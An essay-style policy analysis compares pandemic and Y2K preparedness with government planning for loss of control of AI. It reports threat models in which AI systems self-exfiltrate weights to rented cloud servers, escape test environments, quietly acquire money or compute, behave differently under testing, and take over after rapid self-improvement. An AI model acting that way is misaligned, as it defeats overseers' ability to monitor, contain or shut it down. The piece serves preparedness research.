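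OPPR, the pandemic office that Congress created, was a model for some early proposals on AI. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended an office that would forecast dangerous capabilities, write response plans and alert the president in an emergency. In his Georgetown article, Wasil listed the features of OPPR that he thought worth copying, including its duty to clarify which agency does what, its drills and its closeness to the president. He was describing what the law required of OPPR, before anyone could see how the office would fare under another president. OPPR's last staff left about a year after *AI Emergency Preparedness* appeared.

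An office close to the president has access to him but also depends on him. The CDC and the national stockpile, which belong to a department and have their own appropriations, survived every change of president, although their budgets shrank at times. An AI emergency office might last longer in a department, but it would have less power to settle disputes between departments.

The claim about enemies is the weakest of the three. Congress funded the influenza programme even though there was no enemy, and the United States knew al-Qaeda was an enemy but did not prepare for the attacks of September 2001.

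American officials do see an opponent in AI policy, because they think they are competing with China, and this mostly gives them a reason to build AI faster. In their loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and his colleagues assume that national security officials have heard that AI could start to improve itself uncontrollably and don't dismiss the idea, but consider China and AI-enabled weapons more pressing.

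An older planning exercise shows how a preference for planning against enemies can affect the details of preparation. In the 2000s the Department of Homeland Security used 15 imagined disasters to work out which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards dealing with attacks. An influenza pandemic was one of the other three. A similar set of scenarios for AI could easily consist mostly of foreign spies and criminal hackers, and the government's 2024 exercises concentrated on attacks against AI systems.

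### Would gradual progress give governments time to learn?

Some people expect AI to become more powerful gradually, over years, and find this reassuring. Governments could learn from the failures of weaker systems and act on early signs of trouble, and experts would have time to agree that the problem was serious.

Governments had all these advantages before COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. SARS had shown how dangerous a coronavirus could be. Western countries had more than a month's notice while the disease spread in China, yet many people dismissed it as no worse than influenza until March.

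Officials can also learn the wrong lesson from a small disaster, as American health officials did when their experience with SARS led them to doubt that people without symptoms were spreading the virus that causes COVID-19. They may make a similar mistake with the AI agents that companies caught breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026. Officials who study those cases will learn to look for similar attacks, and could overlook an agent that quietly acquires money or computing power.

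COVID-19 went from an unknown disease to a pandemic in about ten weeks, so the spring of 2020 is a poor model for gradual change from AI. The twenty years before are a better one, because governments had plenty of time and several smaller outbreaks to learn from. Familiarity with AI might not help much, even if everybody notices it transforming the economy, as everybody noticed cars. Someone with a harmless robot in the kitchen could take it as evidence that the experts are exaggerating.

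Another objection is that the causes of misbehaviour may change little as AI systems grow stronger, so developers could find and fix them in weak systems first. Developers can also choose not to release a system, an option nobody has with a natural virus. And a two-month response, like that of many countries in 2020, is disastrous when infections double every three days but adequate for a problem that develops over several years.

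How much this helps depends on how fast AI improves. In a scenario by Wasil and his colleagues, a company uses an AI system that already makes its research two to three times faster. The next system makes it ten times faster and, within a few days to a few months, becomes more intelligent than the best human scientists. A government that needs two months to react might act in time if this takes a few months, but not if it takes a few days.

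### A hazard that companies build

Centuries of records give a rough rate for pandemics, which is the basis for the 4 per cent chance that an official on a two-year posting will face one. Nobody can do this calculation for loss of control. If the chance were 10 per cent a year, the same official would face a 19 per cent risk (1 − 0.9²), and neglecting it would be a gamble. At 0.1 per cent a year, the risk would be 0.2 per cent, and almost every official could ignore it without consequences. Both rates are invented, and there are no past cases to help choose between them.

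According to Mengesha and his colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that assessors expect less than once in 100,000 years. Because loss of control has no agreed probability, an official who wants to include it must first produce an estimate that most experts would dispute.

Governments also know less about what to buy to guard against AI loss of control than against a pandemic. In 2005 the Bush administration could order antiviral drugs and pay for faster vaccine production. The nearest thing to a general remedy for loss of control may be the "Off Switch" that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) urges governments to build. This is the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, for example by monitoring and controlling the specialised chips it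 requires. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers human extinction the likely result of the present course.

Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the danger should want the ability to stop. In that respect the Off Switch resembles a stockpile, which a country keeps in the hope of never using it, but it is more dangerous than a warehouse of masks because a system that can shut down computing around the world gives great power to whoever controls it. Barnett and Scher rate their own preferred scenario as a medium risk for "lock-in", which includes a lasting global dictatorship. They also say it would be hard to set up and would delay the benefits of AI.

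The most important difference from a natural pandemic is that companies build the hazard on purpose. This should make prevention easier, because a government can inspect a small number of developers or order them to stop, and those developers have offices, employees and licences to lose. Governments have no such power over a virus circulating in bats. The Georgetown article notes that authorities already restrict dangerous biological research to approved facilities, while the most powerful AI comes from technology companies that tend to move fast.

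But companies also have reasons to resist. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that a developer gains from speed and market share, while the benefits of being ready for a crisis go to everyone. It adds that companies prefer vague plans because a precise promise to stop under certain conditions would weaken their position with regulators and rivals. In the scenario by Wasil and his colleagues, executives refuse the safety team's request for a pause because they believe a less careful competitor would get there first.

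Governments may also want the AI systems that create the hazard, whereas no American president wanted a more contagious virus. The head of Trump's AI task force has said that the risk of not being first is high. The pandemic record does little to help predict how officials will handle a danger that they are trying to create. The history of nuclear weapons might be a better guide.

Officials may at least get better tactical warning. Developers test their models and can read records of what the models did, so evidence of a problem may exist before anyone is hurt. But that evidence belongs to the company, which may not share it promptly. Unlike a virus, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

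### The Year 2000 problem as a counter-case

People compare AI risk to the pandemic partly because the pandemic went badly. Disasters that governments prevent seldom lead to public inquiries, so anyone who looks for lessons in famous cases will find mostly failures. The Year 2000 computer problem is a useful check because governments did prepare for it.

For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000 many programs would have read "00" as 1900 and might have miscalculated pensions, rejected valid payments or stopped working. The Social Security Administration began repairing its software in 1989. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen, a former budget official, to coordinate the work. Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency money that October and passed a law to protect companies that shared information about the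 problem.

The federal government spent about $8.5 billion, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at around $100 billion. The armed forces also took part. Russian officers spent the New Year at an air base in Colorado, watching missile warning data alongside Americans in case a computer fault looked like an attack.

Very little went wrong when the date changed to 2000. The Pentagon could not process data from some spy satellites for several hours, but power, banking and air travel continued. Critics concluded that much of the money spent on repairs was wasted, noting that Italy had started late and also had few failures. Others credited the repairs, including those that multinational companies made abroad. The dispute shows how hard it is to get credit for preparation, even when nothing bad happens.

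Officials acted on the Year 2000 computer date problem even though no enemy was behind it and it had never caused a disaster. Governments can therefore prepare for a threat without an enemy or a past catastrophe. The table shows what made this problem easier.

| Feature | Pandemic | Year 2000 problem | Loss of control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Unknown | Known exactly | Unknown |
| Past cases | Several a century | None | None, apart from small incidents |
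| Remedy | Partly known | Known but laborious | Largely unknown |
| Who suffers from neglect | The whole population | Mainly the owner of the software and its customers | Possibly everyone |
| End of the work | None | Early 2000 | None in sight |

The Y2K deadline probably mattered most. Officials could not leave the repairs to a successor, because everyone knew who would be in office when it arrived. Banks that ignored the problem also risked their own accounts, so acting in their own interest served the public. Koskinen's council could close in 2000 without harm, so it never had to continue under a president who did not support it.

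Loss of control differs from the Year 2000 problem on all of these points. The main similarity is that people wrote the software and could in principle repair it. The Year 2000 example therefore limits the argument from pandemics but does not refute it. Governments will probably neglect work on AI that has no deadline and needs money every year, but they may manage a task that has a deadline and someone responsible for it. The White House accord already gives companies a few such tasks, with deadlines for hiring auditors and agreeing on minimum standards.

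### Planning without a forecast

Mengesha and his colleagues take a different lesson from COVID-19. Citing the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they note that Britain's preparations for influenza did not account for spread by people without symptoms. They think such gaps result when a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact and then prepares for the top one. Experts disagree so widely about AI that ranking its risks would be even less reliable.

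One proposal is to ask what a government must be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which is most likely. Each crisis is described by three yes-or-no features. For loss of control, these are whether only a few actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself, which gives eight scenarios. Raters then judge whether each capability would help in each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it.

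In a trial, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed. It judged that a government would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 at once, with no substitute for any of them, while biological scenarios needed few. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, its chance of having them all would be:

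0.9¹² ≈ 28 per cent

The result is preliminary, as the team says. Its own members did the rating, and each judgement got at most two ratings. The assumption that one gap ruins the whole response may also be too strict. The failure of the CDC's test in February 2020 did the United States serious harm, but masks, distancing and vaccines still saved many lives.

The British example also supports the method less than it appears to. Health officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, but four years later Britain still had no system for large-scale testing and tracing. A wider range of scenarios would have helped little unless someone had been responsible for acting on them. Mengesha and colleagues found the same weakness in Britain's preparations for AI, where nobody is responsible for working out what capabilities the departments collectively need.

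Mengesha's earlier solo paper deals with situations where several organisations must respond together. He borrows from three existing systems. The International Health Regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear accidents, so that nobody has to argue about terminology during an accident. In the United States, a designated federal agency brings together the companies in each critical industry.

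He proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for the same set of imagined crises. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might also require a bond, which an organisation would lose if it failed to act as promised.

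A registry could have exposed the confusion over who was in charge before the Crimson Contagion exercise did. But it could also become a collection of impressive documents, like those that helped the United States reach the top of the Global Health Security Index. Local officials in China held back bad news despite the country's duty to report outbreaks. The bond is the best part of Mengesha's proposal because it would attach a financial cost to empty promises.

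### Six capabilities and one escaped model

Mengesha and his colleagues mention the case of an unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. The table lists six things that helped, or should have helped, the United States in a pandemic and, for each, the nearest American counterpart for such a case. "None known" means the government has not published one, though it may have a secret one.

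| Capability | In a pandemic | Nearest AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The CDC and NCMI look for outbreaks | Developers monitor their own models, and some states require incident reports | Routine independent monitoring |
| Alert threshold | One human case of a pathogen with pandemic potential, in the 2016 playbook | A federal definition of a control incident | Threshold for a national emergency: none known |
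| Named lead | HHS, with FEMA in support | A task force that makes policy | Lead for an emergency response: none known |
| Playbook | The 2016 playbook and the 2018 plan | Ten voluntary practices for companies | Government playbook: none known |
| Stockpile | Masks, drugs and vaccines | The proposed Off Switch | Working equivalent: none known |
| Exercise | Crimson Contagion | Two tabletops in 2024 on attacks against AI systems | Exercise on loss of control: none known |

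The first person to notice that a model has escaped might be an engineer who sees unexplained network traffic. Wasil and his colleagues worried that such a person would not know whom to call, or that the official who answered would not see why the news mattered. They recommended a hotline with specially trained staff, regular government interviews with employees of the leading AI developers, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. The auditors that companies have promised to hire would do part of an inspector's job while working for the company they audit.

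Somebody then has to decide whether this is a national emergency. Wasil complained that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told agencies how to look for dangerous capabilities but not what to do after finding one. The federal guidance of October 2026 tells companies what to do in that case, but it doesn't tell the government. Mengesha explains that the threshold for an emergency is hard to set because frequent false alarms undermine officials' credibility, while a high threshold lets damage build up unnoticed. He cites experiments based on climate change in which players stopped cooperating once they were unsure at what point disaster would occur.

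The developer can switch off its own machines, but the copy is running on another company's machines, perhaps in another country. Only a government could order that company to disconnect them. The American government named a lead in its pandemic plans, but it has not publicly given any department the job of ordering such a disconnection.

For the first 48 hours, Wasil and his colleagues advise the government to stop further development of the dangerous model, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts. Securing the weights would come too late here, because the model has already copied them. They admit that the government has few options once weights have spread, and they recommend concentrating on preventing theft.

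An exercise would be the easiest of the six to arrange. Officials from the departments could spend an afternoon working through this scenario with a developer and a cloud company. They would probably discover that several of them expected someone else to call the data centre.

### Is the risk too speculative to plan for?

Some computer scientists think governments should not plan for loss of control, or should do so only incidentally. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in machine learning, compared fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued more carefully that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events and no accepted theory to base them on. They argued that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile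 even if the risk were negligible.

The pandemic record gives this view some support. The stockpile bought anthrax vaccine for an attack that never came, using money that could have replaced its masks.

Wasil and his colleagues reply that a threat only has to be plausible to deserve preparation. They base their scenarios on five assumptions about AI, including that developers may be unable to control their systems' goals, and they concede that their story of an AI takeover is quite unlikely as told. Plausibility alone is too low a standard, because a government that prepared fully for every plausible danger would run out of money. Most of the other shocks in the 2008 edition of Global Trends were plausible too, and five never happened.

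Ng's comparison is less convincing now that AI agents have broken out of test environments and attacked real organisations. But these incidents show only that companies can briefly lose control of their agents. A sceptic can still reasonably doubt that any system could escape permanently, or that today's failures reveal much about systems that could.

The disagreement matters less for cheap measures. Naming a lead department, keeping a list of contacts at each cloud company and holding a yearly exercise would also help against an ordinary cyberattack, so they pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. In the trial by Mengesha and his colleagues, getting institutions to work together ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might have.

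However, when the team counted only capabilities that would change the outcome of a crisis, that kind of coordination qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while the ability to contain AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent. Containment is expensive and intrusive, and a government that considers the risk of losing control negligible has much less reason to pay for it.
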